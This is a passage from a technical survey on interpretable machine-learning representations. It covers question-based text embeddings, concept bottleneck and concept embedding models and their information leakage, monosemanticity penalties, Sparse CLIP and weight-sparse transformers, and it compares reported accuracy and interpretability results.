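In one of Oda and colleagues' own examples, which compares two texts about low blood pressure, the question whether the information relates to health or medical conditions becomes "Does the article discuss physical or anatomical concepts?" But a text can be about health, such as the cost of health insurance, without discussing anatomy. The method also doesn't check whether its own classifier would answer "yes" to the general question. Comparing the two answers would be an easy way to catch some bad replacements.

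Even an accurate summary leaves out details that determined the similarity score. Two articles about the same species of fly and two articles about different insects could both get the explanation "both concern insects", although the first pair is much more similar. A general question may also replace one shared answer or thirty, and the list of general questions doesn't show how many. Readers can use the shorter explanation to learn roughly what two texts have in common, but not to reconstruct the score.

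### Medical questions

General-purpose questions can be too vague for specialised texts. For the lung-cancer note, CQG-MBQA's strongest questions included whether the text discusses medical conditions and whether it avoids promoting extreme diets. Both answers are correct, but they reveal almost nothing about the patient.

Tang and colleagues use UMLS, a large database of medical concepts, to write more specific questions. They sort five million medical paragraphs into 2,500 clusters, identify the concepts in each cluster, and give a language model these concepts and the example texts. This produces 8,855 questions.

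They then compute the embedding in two ways. One trains classifiers, as Sun and colleagues did. The other embeds the text and the questions with a dense medical model called MedEmbed, then sets the entries for the 256 questions closest to the text to 1. This method needs no training and never answers the questions. The version in the table also avoids choosing questions too similar to one another.

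| | Clustering | Similarity | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedEmbed (dense) | 44.58 | 86.99 | 49.37 |
| 256 closest questions | 44.90 | 79.66 | 41.10 |
| Classifier answers | 43.61 | 61.88 | 32.15 |
| CQG-MBQA | 41.07 | 54.97 | 26.40 |

The closest-question version matches MedEmbed on clustering but not on similarity or retrieval. The similarity test has only 100 sentence pairs, so small differences on it mean little. Removing UMLS lowered the closest-question version's retrieval score from 41.10 to 37.69.

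Switching from classifiers to closest questions raised retrieval much more, by nine points, but a 1 now means only that the question is on a related subject, not that its answer is "yes". For example, one of the three strongest questions for the lung-cancer note was "Is there evidence of a bacterial infection affecting heart valves or cardiac tissue?", though the note mentions no infection. A reader who took the 1 for a "yes" would wrongly conclude that the patient had signs of such an infection.

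### Whether the answers are reliable

Classifier answers are often wrong too. As mentioned earlier, Sun and colleagues' classifiers agree with GPT-4o-mini on 96% of answers, but most answers are "no". When a classifier answers "yes", GPT-4o-mini disagrees 26% of the time. Explanations of similarity list only shared "yes" answers, so the 26% is the more relevant figure for a reader. The error rate may be even higher on ordinary texts, because half of the texts sampled for each question came from the cluster the question was written for, where "yes" should be more common.

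GPT-4o-mini's own answers can also be wrong. Benara and colleagues tested several language models on 54 yes/no classification datasets. The models were fairly accurate on average, but close to chance at judging whether a text was about mathematics research. The texts that weren't came from fields such as chemistry and also contained numbers and equations, so the models answered "yes" to most of them.

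Even a correct answer does not show how the system reached it. A CQG-MBQA classifier works from an uninterpretable AnglE embedding, so it might answer "yes" to "Is the research based on data collected from human participants?" because the text sounds like a medical abstract. A reader can see from the question what the classifier was trained to predict, but not which features of the text it relied on. QA-Emb has a similar problem because its answers come from a large language model.

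The best test would be to have people use the embeddings, as Park, Kim and Ko did in the search experiment described earlier. For embeddings made of questions or anchors, researchers have relied mostly on cognitive load and selected examples. Oda and colleagues say their method needs more comprehensive human evaluation, Wang and colleagues call for more work on human evaluation, and Tang and colleagues leave tests in real clinical work to future research.

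## Image classifiers built on named concepts

The usual image classifier built on concepts chosen in advance is a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts named concepts from an image and then predicts the image's class from those concepts alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested the design on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 yes/no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, as the concepts. A neural network estimates the attributes, and a single linear layer turns the estimates into a score for each species.

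The model predicts from the attributes alone, so a person can correct a prediction by changing an attribute. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a black bird with a black beak. If the model has labelled the bird's size "medium" and predicted a crow, changing the size to "large" may change the prediction to a raven.

Koh and colleagues trained the two stages in three ways. In the independent version, the species layer learns from the human attribute labels. In the sequential version, it learns from the network's estimates of the attributes. In the joint version, the stages train together to reduce the species error plus *λ* times the attribute error. For comparison, they trained a standard network and a multitask network, which learns to predict the attributes but doesn't have to use them to predict the species. They also graded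 arthritis in knee x-rays using ten concepts, such as bone spurs.

| Model | Bird species error | X-ray grading error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17.5% | 0.441 |
| Multitask | 16.2% | 0.425 |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 0.435 |

The bottleneck did not hurt performance on the x-rays, where radiologists use the same concepts to assign the grade. On birds, even the best bottleneck made more errors than the standard network. The multitask network, a fairer comparison because it was trained on the same attribute labels, made fewer errors than either. Learning the attributes therefore helped, but having to classify through them lowered accuracy by 3.7 points compared with the multitask network.

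### When the list is incomplete

A classifier can predict every concept correctly and still misclassify images if the concepts do not distinguish the classes. For example, two breeds of dog both have a head, a torso and a tail, so a list of those parts cannot separate them. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme case in PartImageNet, a dataset with 158 classes but only 40 concepts. A classifier given the correct concept labels classified about 12% of the images correctly, while an ordinary ResNet-50 classified 77% correctly.

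Longer lists take more work if people have to label every photograph. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Das and colleagues, 2023), GPT-3 writes the concepts and CLIP replaces the human labelers by rating how well each concept fits each image. The model learns to reproduce those ratings, much as in Shen and colleagues' interpretability score. With 4,523 concepts, it reached about 72% accuracy on ImageNet. When GPT-3 wrote a new list, accuracy hardly changed, but the concepts behind a particular decision could be quite different.

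Some generated concepts make no sense for photographs. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) found "loud, rasping voice" and "a Mohs hardness of 10" in lists for birds. In *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), general lists written in advance gave accuracies 2.3 to 2.9 points higher than lists from language models. But a phrase that describes nothing visible can still be useful to the classifier, because CLIP still scores how well the phrase fits a photograph, and the score may differ between species.

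### Leakage

Leakage means that a concept's score contains information about the class that the concept's true value does not. Suppose the only concept is "has black wings", which is true of both crows and ravens. Knowing that it is true gives 0 bits of information about which of the two birds is in a photograph. Now suppose the network gives every raven a score of 0.99 and every crow a score of 0.90. Both round to "yes", so the concept predictions are 100% correct. But a classifier can compute

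100 × (score − 0.95),

which is +4 for ravens and −5 for crows, and always name the right species. If the two birds are equally common, the score contains 1 bit of information about the species.

Leakage also makes corrections unreliable. If a person sees that a crow's wings are plainly black and raises the score from 0.90 to 1, the result becomes +5, and the model misclassifies the crow as a raven.

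Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, describe a similar case with handwritten digits. The concepts were "4" and "5", the task was to tell odd digits from even ones, and the dataset contained no 4s or 5s. Continuous ("soft") scores for these irrelevant concepts still helped predict whether a digit was odd or even. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports that soft scores gave high accuracy even when the concept labels were uninformative by design, but accuracy fell to about 50% when the scores were rounded to 0 or 1 ("hard" labels).

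A common measure of leakage for a concept with true value *c* and predicted value *ĉ* is

max(0, [*I*(*ĉ*; *y*) − *I*(*c*; *y*)] / *H*(*y*)),

where *y* is the class, *I* is mutual information and *H*(*y*) is the uncertainty about the class. The black-wings score has the maximum leakage of 1. Alshami and colleagues found almost no leakage in hard models and more in soft ones. The accuracies differ accordingly:

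| | Birds | PartImageNet | Pascal-Part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard bottlenecks | 72–73% | 9–10% | 52–70% |
| Soft bottlenecks | 70–74% | 71–75% | 80–83% |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 73% | 77% | 89% |

On PartImageNet, the soft models beat the classifier given the correct concept labels by about 60 points, so most of their accuracy must come from information that the labels do not contain. Some of that information may be reasonable detail, such as how much of a part is visible, but a reader cannot tell whether it is. The models also predicted at least 98% of the concept labels correctly, so measuring concept accuracy does not reveal the problem.

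#### Low leakage does not guarantee meaningful concepts

On birds, the hard models matched the standard network with almost no leakage, but the way researchers usually prepare this dataset makes the result weaker evidence that a good enough list of named concepts doesn't reduce performance. Koh and colleagues gave all training photographs of a species the same attributes by majority vote, so a bird from a black-winged species is labelled as having black wings even if a branch hides them. The 112 attributes then work as a code for the species, which a network can output by recognising the species directly, without detecting any individual attribute.

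Alshami and colleagues found signs that the models had memorised a list of attributes for each species. They tested the models on artificial images of birds in which one attribute had been replaced by another. The models detected the new attribute only 28–34% of the time, which is worse than chance.

A model can avoid leakage by not using its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a leakage score of 0.0017 for a design called ECBM, compared with 0.0523 for a standard bottleneck. ECBM scored so low because it predicts the class from the image, not from the concepts.

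Reducing leakage does not always reduce accuracy. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) penalises extra information about the image in concept scores, and reports less leakage and higher accuracy on both concepts and classes. This is possible if the concepts are informative enough for the task. The penalty could not fix a hard classifier's low accuracy on PartImageNet, which is only 12% even with perfect concept predictions.

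### A vector for each concept

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues designed Concept Embedding Models (CEMs) to stay accurate when the list is incomplete. A CEM represents each concept by a vector, for example of 16 numbers, instead of a single score. The network computes one vector *v*⁺ for the concept being present and another, *v*⁻, for its being absent. It then estimates the probability *p* that the concept is present and passes the mixture

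*v* = *p v*⁺ + (1 − *p*) *v*⁻

to the classifier. If the model gives "white wings" a probability of 0.1 and a person can see that the wings are white, the person sets *p* to 1, which replaces the mixture with *v*⁺. Training includes random corrections of this kind, so the classifier learns to respond to them.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report that concept embedding models (CEMs) match or beat ordinary networks, and say these models overcome the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. One of their tests used photographs of faces, with six yes/no concepts and 256 classes. The concepts have only 64 possible combinations, too few to distinguish the classes, but the CEM was still about five points more accurate than a network trained without concepts.

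However, the vectors must then contain unnamed information that the six answers do not. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that CEMs may be less interpretable than standard bottlenecks because their vectors tend to amplify leakage. In a single training run, *Measuring What Matters* found a leakage score of 0.0982 for a CEM, almost twice that of the standard bottleneck.

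Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues argue that the vectors in a concept embedding model (CEM) are interpretable because training ties each one to its concept. They tested this by grouping images by their vectors for a concept and checking whether images in the same group had the same label for it. CEMs did about as well as bottlenecks with one score per concept, or better. Correcting a CEM's concepts also improved its predictions. When they trained a CEM on a quarter of the bird attributes, a simple classifier could predict the remaining attributes from its vectors with 94.3% accuracy, compared with 91.8% for a hybrid model, which adds unnamed dimensions to a standard bottleneck.

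These tests show that the vectors contain their concepts, but do not rule out that they also contain other information. With the usual bird labels, a vector that encoded only the species would pass the grouping test once there were enough groups, because all birds of a species share the same labels. The vectors for "has white wings" form smaller groups by species. Information about the species could also explain why the vectors can predict other attributes.

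CEMs also tolerated a few deliberately wrong corrections better than standard bottlenecks did. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that the "incorrect" vectors still carry information about the task. This protects against users' mistakes, but the classifier then relies on more than whether each concept is present. A user can read and correct the probabilities but cannot read the other information the classifier uses.

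### Accuracy and correct concepts

Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, checked whether the concepts a model uses agree with what people saw in each photograph. They used 312 bird attributes and had the models select a few for each image. Some models learned the attributes from human labels, while others used CLIP's ratings. Panousis and Marcos then combined three quantities into a score called Clarity:

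- Sparsity (*S*) is the share of concepts that are inactive.
- Precision (*P*) is the share of active concepts that the annotators marked as present.
- Accuracy (*A*) is the share of images that the model classifies correctly.

Clarity is their harmonic mean, 3 / (1/*S* + 1/*P* + 1/*A*), so one low value pulls the whole score down. Dreyer and colleagues use the same name for a different measure, which compares the images that activate a unit.

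| Model | Accuracy | Sparsity | Precision | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ratings, most accurate | 83.2% | 83.7% | 15.3% | 0.33 |
| Human labels, most accurate | 80.0% | 84.3% | 33.9% | 0.56 |
| Human labels, highest Clarity | 77.5% | 96.6% | 53.8% | 0.72 |

The most accurate model activated about 51 concepts per photograph, and the annotators agreed with only about eight of them. Two example birds in the paper have 28 and 30 of the 312 attributes, so choosing attributes at random would give a precision of about 9%, not far below the model's 15.3%. The model with the highest Clarity activated about 11 concepts, and more than half were correct.

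These two models differ in where their concept scores come from as well as in how they select concepts, so it is fairer to compare the two models trained on human labels. In that comparison, precision rose by 20 points and accuracy fell by 2.5 points. Some apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, point out that a single non-expert labelled each attribute, and that "red belly" and "rufous belly" are easy to confuse.

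Clarity is unsuitable for measuring a trade-off because it rises with accuracy even if the concepts get no better. Precision is more informative. In one study, 50 participants saw a model's active concepts and judged whether it had classified the image correctly. Their average confidence in a model correlated at 0.97 with its Clarity and 0.94 with its precision. But confidence measures how much people trusted the models, not whether they could tell right predictions from wrong ones.

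### Meaningless concept names

A model's accuracy is no evidence that its concepts are readable if the model does equally well with meaningless concept names. In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this on bird images, using phrases of one to five random English words as concepts. They scored each concept by CLIP's similarity between the phrase and the image. With 512 phrases, random words were as accurate as attributes written by GPT-3. Accuracy with random words fell slightly at 256 phrases and sharply at 64.

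As with the anchors in LDIR, enough phrases can preserve the whole embedding, whatever the phrases mean. In *VLG-CBM*, Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) prove an upper bound on the error from using fewer. If one replaces a *d*-dimensional embedding with its values along *k* random directions, the average squared error in reproducing a linear classifier is at most proportional to 1 − *k*/*d* and reaches zero when *k* = *d*.

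Srivastava and colleagues recommend comparing models that use only about five concepts per class, because random directions do much worse under this limit. On ImageNet, random directions reached 41.5% accuracy, while the label-free model, which uses named concepts, reached 60.3%. On birds, however, random directions did better, with 68.9% against the label-free model's 53.5%.

#### Labels that give away the class

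Srivastava and colleagues' model, VLG-CBM, scored 75.8% on birds with five concepts per class. It uses an object detector to check whether a concept is visible, but only in images of the classes for which a language model suggested that concept. When De Santis and colleagues replaced the concept names with random words, the model still came close to the original network's accuracy, using only one or two concepts per prediction.

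If the detector looks for "volcano" only in photographs of cardinals, every image labelled "volcano" shows a cardinal, so learning to predict "volcano" amounts to learning to recognise cardinals. When De Santis and colleagues had the detector look for every concept in every image, accuracy fell considerably for both real and random names, and using fewer concepts lowered it further.

M-CBM starts with concepts that a trained network already uses. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) extracts them, and GPT-4.1 names them and labels up to about 1,000 images for each concept. A new bottleneck then learns to predict these labels. The table shows accuracy when five concepts, on average, account for at least 95% of the total contribution to a class's score.

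| | Original network | M-CBM | VLG-CBM, every concept checked in every image | Label-free model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 76.7% | 73.7% | 69.1% | 58.1% |
| Skin lesions | 79.4% | 72.8% | 64.6% | 61.4% |
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 72.2% | – | 62.2% |

On bird images, M-CBM was more accurate with real concept names than with random words when it used three to five concepts. With ten or more, the two were about equally accurate. Even with three to five concepts, random words did much better than guessing, so some leakage remains.

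### What requiring named concepts costs

With five concepts, M-CBM loses 3 points on birds, 4 on ImageNet and 6.6 on skin lesions. Relying only on the named concepts may lose more, because leakage probably supplies some of the remaining accuracy. On ImageNet, the gap to the original network was 14 points for the label-free model and only 4 for M-CBM, so future methods that choose and label concepts better may narrow it further.

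How much performance a classifier loses depends heavily on whether its concepts suit the task. Ten clinical concepts were enough to grade knee x-rays, but 40 parts were far from adequate for the 158 classes of PartImageNet. Concepts that work for one set of classes may also be useless for another. Bird attributes would not help with searching a collection of street scenes, so a bottleneck that matched a standard network on birds would not show that named concepts can replace a general-purpose embedding such as CLIP's.

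## Training with an interpretability constraint from the start

To test whether interpretability itself lowers performance, researchers can train the same network twice on the same data, changing only how strongly training favours interpretable units. This avoids the other differences between published models and, unlike converting a trained network, lets the network learn an interpretable representation from the start.

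A training experiment measures all the effects of a change to training, which may go beyond readability. Shen and colleagues' fine-tuning, for example, also gave the networks extra training. A change might also keep the network from overfitting, or control a property that has little to do with what people understand.

### Penalising and promoting selective units

The early experiments studied single units in image classifiers. Researchers often studied a unit by removing it from a trained network and measuring how much performance dropped. *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) points out that this can mislead. If two units both detect dogs, removing either one may barely affect performance even though the network needs a dog detector. Removing a unit also can't show whether the network would have performed just as well if it had never learned that kind of unit.

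They therefore changed the training instead. For each unit, they computed a class selectivity index,

SI = (*μ*ₘₐₓ − *μ*ᵣₑₛₜ) / (*μ*ₘₐₓ + *μ*ᵣₑₛₜ),

where *μ*ₘₐₓ is the unit's average activation on the class it responds to most and *μ*ᵣₑₛₜ is its average on the other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 on cats and 0.3 on everything else scores 0.5. A unit that responds to only one class scores 1. Training then minimised

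classification loss − *α* × average SI,

so a negative *α* penalises selectivity and a positive one promotes it. They trained 20 networks from different random starts at each setting.

For a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, lowering the average selectivity index from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. At an index of 0.12, accuracy returned to about its original level, and reducing selectivity further did increasing harm. Promoting selectivity lowered accuracy even at the weakest setting tested, and at *α* = 5 accuracy fell to about 25%.

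The other two networks, trained on the small images of CIFAR-10, gained no accuracy from lower selectivity but lost little. A ResNet-20 kept its accuracy when the selectivity index fell by a factor of 2.5 and lost about 2 points when it fell by a factor of 20. A VGG16 lost half a point when the index fell by a factor of 5. Training either network for higher selectivity reduced its accuracy.

A network could avoid the penalty by rotating its representation, so that no single unit is selective but a combination of units still is. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching for the most selective combinations. These also became less selective as the penalty grew, so rotation alone does not explain the results. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the highest selectivity they found hardly changed. Embeddings usually come from the end of a network, where the penalty may have mostly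 hidden the selectivity rather than removed it.

A larger problem is that class selectivity differs from interpretability. A unit that detects wings responds to many kinds of bird and to aeroplanes, so its selectivity index is low, but a person could easily name what it detects. Promoting selectivity discourages such shared features and pushes units towards detecting whole classes. The experiment therefore shows that promoting one narrow kind of interpretable unit lowers accuracy at a fixed network size, but not that promoting units for parts, colours or textures would do so.

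### Monosemantic neurons in language models

Two later studies give opposite advice about monosemantic neurons. Wang, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Emergence*, propose that such neurons hold large models back. They started from the observation that, in the Pythia family of language models, switching off a neuron that responds to French raised the loss on French text less in the larger models. This may be because larger models rely less on monosemantic neurons, as the researchers suggest, or because they have several neurons for French.

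To find monosemantic neurons during training without a list of concepts, they score each activation *z* by

*φ* = (*z* − *z̄*)² / *S*²,

where *z̄* and *S*² are the mean and variance of the neuron's earlier activations. If a neuron has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, and reaches 7 on a picture of a cat, it scores 9. The reasoning is that a neuron devoted to one concept is quiet most of the time and then stands out.

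In each batch, the method takes the neuron with the highest score and passes its average value to the next layer in place of its actual value, so the rest of the network can't use that neuron's signal. The method also reverses the gradient that reaches the neuron, which moves its activation towards the average.

The gains were small. BERT's average score on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, rose from 79.6 to 80.2, and to 80.5 with tuning of the method's settings. On ImageNet, two Swin transformers gained 0.2 percentage points and a third, the largest, gained nothing. Most of these experiments fine-tuned existing models. When Wang and colleagues used the method in the longer initial training of a rainfall-forecasting model, the model's two error measures after fine-tuning were 0.18% and 1.29% lower than without the method.

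Lower monosemanticity probably did not cause these gains. The neurons' monosemanticity scores fell by an average of 0.013% after a training update, compared with 0.003% in ordinary training. Wang and colleagues attribute the small change to a low learning rate. They also tried two simpler versions that replace the neuron's value but don't reverse its gradient. These slightly raised the monosemanticity scores, yet on the two smaller Swin transformers they came within 0.1 points of the full method's accuracy. On GLUE they helped less, with scores of 79.6 and 79.8. The gains may come from keeping the network from depending on one strongly active neuron, which all three versions do.

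In *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024) recommend encouraging monosemanticity. They first estimated monosemanticity from the models' weights and found no relationship with model size. GPT-2 models with 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters scored higher than one with 355 million, but a similar model with 2.7 billion scored lower than all three.

They then trained Llama models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a language model to favour the responses that people prefer. They added a penalty,

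‖*zz*ᵀ − *I*‖²,

which is zero when the activations *z* are completely uncorrelated. As a measure of monosemanticity, they used 1 minus the cosine similarity between the activations for different inputs.

With GPT-3.5 as the judge, the penalty raised the share of acceptable responses to toxic prompts from 44% to 56% for Llama 2 and from 30% to 43% for its chat version, but only from 56% to 57% for Llama 3. All three models also improved on the other two datasets. A different penalty that directly favours sparse activations beat plain DPO in only five of the nine comparisons.

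#### The findings do not conflict

The two groups use "monosemanticity" for different properties. Suppose a French text moves one neuron 10 standard deviations from its mean, and the other neurons have similar standard deviations. A rotation could spread this signal evenly over 100 neurons, moving each by about one standard deviation, since 100 × 1² = 10². Wang and colleagues' score would fall from 100 for the one neuron to about 1 for each of the 100. Yan and colleagues' measure would not change, because it is based on cosine similarities, which rotation preserves.

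A network can therefore have few neurons with extreme activations and still represent different inputs very differently. Yan and colleagues' measure cannot show whether a single neuron represents a single concept, because its value is the same for every rotation of the representation. Wang and colleagues' score can, at best, show that a neuron responds rarely and strongly. A neuron that responds this way to "scalar", "tablespoon" and "dystrophy" would score as well as one that responds this way to French.

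Both methods may also have worked by reducing overfitting. Yan and colleagues partly explain their result this way, since DPO overfits easily when there are few examples of people's preferences. Neither study is strong evidence about whether readable neurons help or hurt performance.

### Word vectors with assigned meanings

In *Imparting Interpretability to Word Embeddings while Preserving Semantic Structure*, Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2018) gave each dimension a meaning before training by assigning it a category from Roget's Thesaurus. They modified GloVe, which learns a word vector *w* and a context vector *w̃* for every word so that their inner products reflect how often words occur together. For each word in a dimension's category, they added a penalty that falls as the word's value on that dimension rises, from 0.5 at a value of 0 to 0.18 at 0.5 and 0.05 at 2. Training therefore pushes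 these words up the dimension, but less strongly the higher they already are.

Words missing from the thesaurus moved along with related words that were in it. Şenel and colleagues report that the dimensions became more interpretable, including in word intrusion tests with people, and that performance did not fall on word similarity, analogies or sentiment classification.

The constraint should reduce performance little, because GloVe's original objective depends on the vectors only through their inner products. Rotating all the vectors together therefore doesn't change how well they fit, and the added term can favour rotations whose axes match the thesaurus categories. Performance could still drop if no rotation matches the categories well, for example because two of them overlap heavily.

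### Sparse CLIP

Sparse CLIP applies an interpretability constraint to a modern embedding model trained at large scale. Qin and colleagues changed CLIP's final layer by setting negative outputs to zero and widening the embedding. Training still brings matching images and captions together and pushes mismatched ones apart.

Non-negative outputs lead to sparsity because the cosine similarity of two non-negative embeddings cannot be below zero, and it is zero only if they share no active dimensions. Suppose a photograph activates "dog" and "grass", and an unrelated caption activates "boat" and "sea". Their similarity is zero. If both also activated "outdoors", their similarity would be higher, and training would push to remove the overlap. This favours giving unrelated inputs separate dimensions, which requires many dimensions. Qin and colleagues also cite a proof that this kind of training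 is equivalent to non-negative matrix factorisation, a method that describes data as sums of parts.

#### Small experiments

They first trained small models on 15 million image–caption pairs to see which changes mattered:

- Setting negative outputs to zero without widening the embedding lowered ImageNet accuracy.
- Widening the embedding raised accuracy only when the outputs were non-negative. The number of active dimensions levelled off as the width grew.
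- Two more direct ways of forcing sparsity, a penalty on large activations and a limit of 512 active dimensions, gave much lower accuracy. Both made the embeddings very sparse from the start of training, while non-negative outputs let sparsity develop gradually.

Qin and colleagues also found that lowering the cap on CLIP's logit scale consistently made the embeddings sparser. The logit scale is a learned number by which CLIP multiplies its cosine similarities before turning them into probabilities. If the scale is 50, a pair that is 0.1 more similar than another gets odds about 148 times as high (*e*⁵). At 40, the ratio is only about 55 (*e*⁴). A lower cap therefore requires larger differences in similarity to separate pairs, which may push unrelated inputs to share fewer dimensions, though Qin and colleagues say they have no complete explanation. At a cap of 20, accuracy fell substantially.

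#### Results at full scale

The full-scale models were trained on 2.2 billion pairs. Their embeddings have 55,296 dimensions, 72 times as many as the dense baseline's 768. A cap of 50 left 0.66% of the dimensions active on average, and a cap of 40 left 0.47%. All figures below are percentages.

| | Dense | Sparse (0.66% active) | Sparser (0.47% active) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot accuracy, average of six general datasets | 75.1 | 75.6 | 75.1 |
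| – ImageNet | 78.0 | 77.1 | 77.0 |
| – ImageNet-A | 67.8 | 71.9 | 70.9 |
| Zero-shot accuracy, average of six specialised datasets | 80.4 | 81.0 | 79.9 |
| Classifying an object inside a marked box | 53.3 | 55.5 | 56.0 |
| Finding the image for a caption | 45.5 | 43.7 | 41.8 |
| Finding the caption for an image | 62.7 | 59.9 | 57.0 |

The sparse model's half-point lead on the general datasets depends on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that ordinary classifiers tend to get wrong. Without that dataset, the dense model would lead by about 0.2 points. With one model at each setting, such small differences could also be due to chance, so the classification results are best read as a tie.

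The retrieval losses are larger and grow as the embedding becomes sparser. Qin and colleagues suggest that their models concentrate on the main subject of an image, while the captions in this test usually describe several things. The better results on single objects in boxes fit this explanation. But the lower cap on the logit scale could also explain part of the loss. Training a dense model with a cap of 50 would show how much of the loss comes from the cap rather than from sparsity.

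The sparse embedding may still contain the information needed for harder tasks. Qin and colleagues connected each image encoder to a language model through a small trained network and tested the combinations on four sets of questions about images. The sparse version beat the dense one on three sets and the sparser version on two. Retrieval compares embeddings by cosine similarity, so it can't make up for a poor arrangement as a trained network can.

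#### How readable the dimensions are

Qin and colleagues used Clarity, the average similarity of the images that activate a dimension, to compare their models with two existing sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for CLIP. The first row gives each dataset's average as a baseline.

| | Clarity, ImageNet | Clarity, web images | Dimensions in use, ImageNet | Active per image, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
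| Dataset baseline | 0.485 | 0.422 | – | – |
| Prisma SAE | 0.519 | 0.509 | 45.1% | 916 |
| Daujotas's SAE | 0.521 | 0.450 | 41.0% | over 10,000 |
| Sparse | 0.549 | 0.542 | 88.3% | 469 |
| Sparser | 0.559 | 0.557 | 85.5% | 344 |

On ImageNet, the sparser model is 0.074 above the baseline, about twice the Prisma SAE's 0.034. Qin and colleagues give no Clarity score for their dense baseline and did not test the dimensions with people, so these results compare two ways of making CLIP sparse but do not measure how much training improved readability.

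Most of the dimensions respond to both images and text, which is an advantage over earlier SAEs trained on CLIP's shared space, whose dimensions mostly responded to one or the other. This lets researchers name a dimension after the words that activate it most. Qin and colleagues did this with a vocabulary of 98,619 words and found dimensions for dogs, cats and the footballer David Beckham.

Some dimensions have unreliable names. One whose top images show British money, buildings and food has mostly city names as its top words. Another has "conjunctivitis" as its main word but also responds to photographs of eye make-up. And an image still has hundreds of active dimensions, so reading 344 of them at five seconds each would take about 29 minutes.

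The comparison with SAEs is weaker than the one with the dense baseline. The Prisma SAE lowered average accuracy from 57.5% to 56.6% on the general datasets and from 71.1% to 69.5% on the specialised ones. But it works on a smaller CLIP model and was trained only on ImageNet, and Qin and colleagues tested the dense embeddings rebuilt from its codes, not the codes themselves. A fair comparison would require training an SAE of the same width on the dense model in the previous table.

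#### Whether the wider layer makes the comparison unequal

The wider final layer adds 14% to the image encoder's parameters, and Qin and colleagues leave open whether the extra parameters or the sparsity explain the gains. Their small-scale experiments suggest that extra parameters alone are not enough, since widening a dense embedding did not improve it. They did not repeat this test at full scale.

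The answer also depends on what counts as the size of an embedding:

| | Dense | Sparse | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | 768 | 55,296 | 72 |
| Active dimensions per image | 768 | about 365 | 0.48 |
| Numbers to store per image | 768 | about 730 | 0.95 |
| Parameters in the image encoder | 100% | 114% | 1.14 |

The third row counts two numbers for each active dimension, its position and its value. By that count, embeddings from the two models take about the same amount of storage. If an embedding must have only 768 dimensions, the small experiments suggest that making its outputs non-negative would lower accuracy. The number of active dimensions also doesn't tightly limit what the sparse model can represent. Which 365 of the 55,296 dimensions are active could by itself encode about 3,200 bits, far more than classification needs.

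### Weight-sparse transformers

While Sparse CLIP limits how many dimensions are active, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, limit how many connections a network has. They trained small language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* explains that this approach is appealing because it guarantees that interactions between parts of the network are sparse.

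Gao and colleagues measure interpretability by the size of circuits, the parts of a network that perform a particular task. They wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping the task loss at a fixed target, then counted the connections that remained.

The circuit for closing strings has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another records whether it is single or double. An attention component, which moves information between positions in the text, then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

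Understanding a circuit can help people predict a model's mistakes. One model determines how many brackets to close at the end of a list by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long list would dilute the average, and the model did fail to close long nested lists. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

#### The frontier

The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with a similar loss on ordinary code. Gao and colleagues then varied the number of non-zero weights and the total number of weights separately to trace the frontier between ability and interpretability.

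Reducing the number of non-zero weights while keeping the total number of weights constant made circuits smaller, and so easier to interpret, but raised the loss. Increasing the total while keeping the number of non-zero weights constant improved both circuit size and loss. A larger model has more choice about where to place the same number of connections, and each neuron has fewer of them. Larger models therefore achieved better combinations of interpretability and performance, but at each size there was still a trade-off between the two. Training on more text also lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

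The slope of the trade-off can depend on how interpretability is measured. In another test, Gao and colleagues allowed each unit in a circuit only two values, so that a reader would need to explain only when it is on and when it is off. The results were noisy, but circuits generally held up better under this restriction when the model had *more* non-zero weights. On this measure, adding non-zero weights tends to improve both ability and interpretability, so the test might show no trade-off even though circuit size does.

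#### Whether small circuits are faithful

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one on two of three tasks. On the third, choosing between a question mark and a full stop, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

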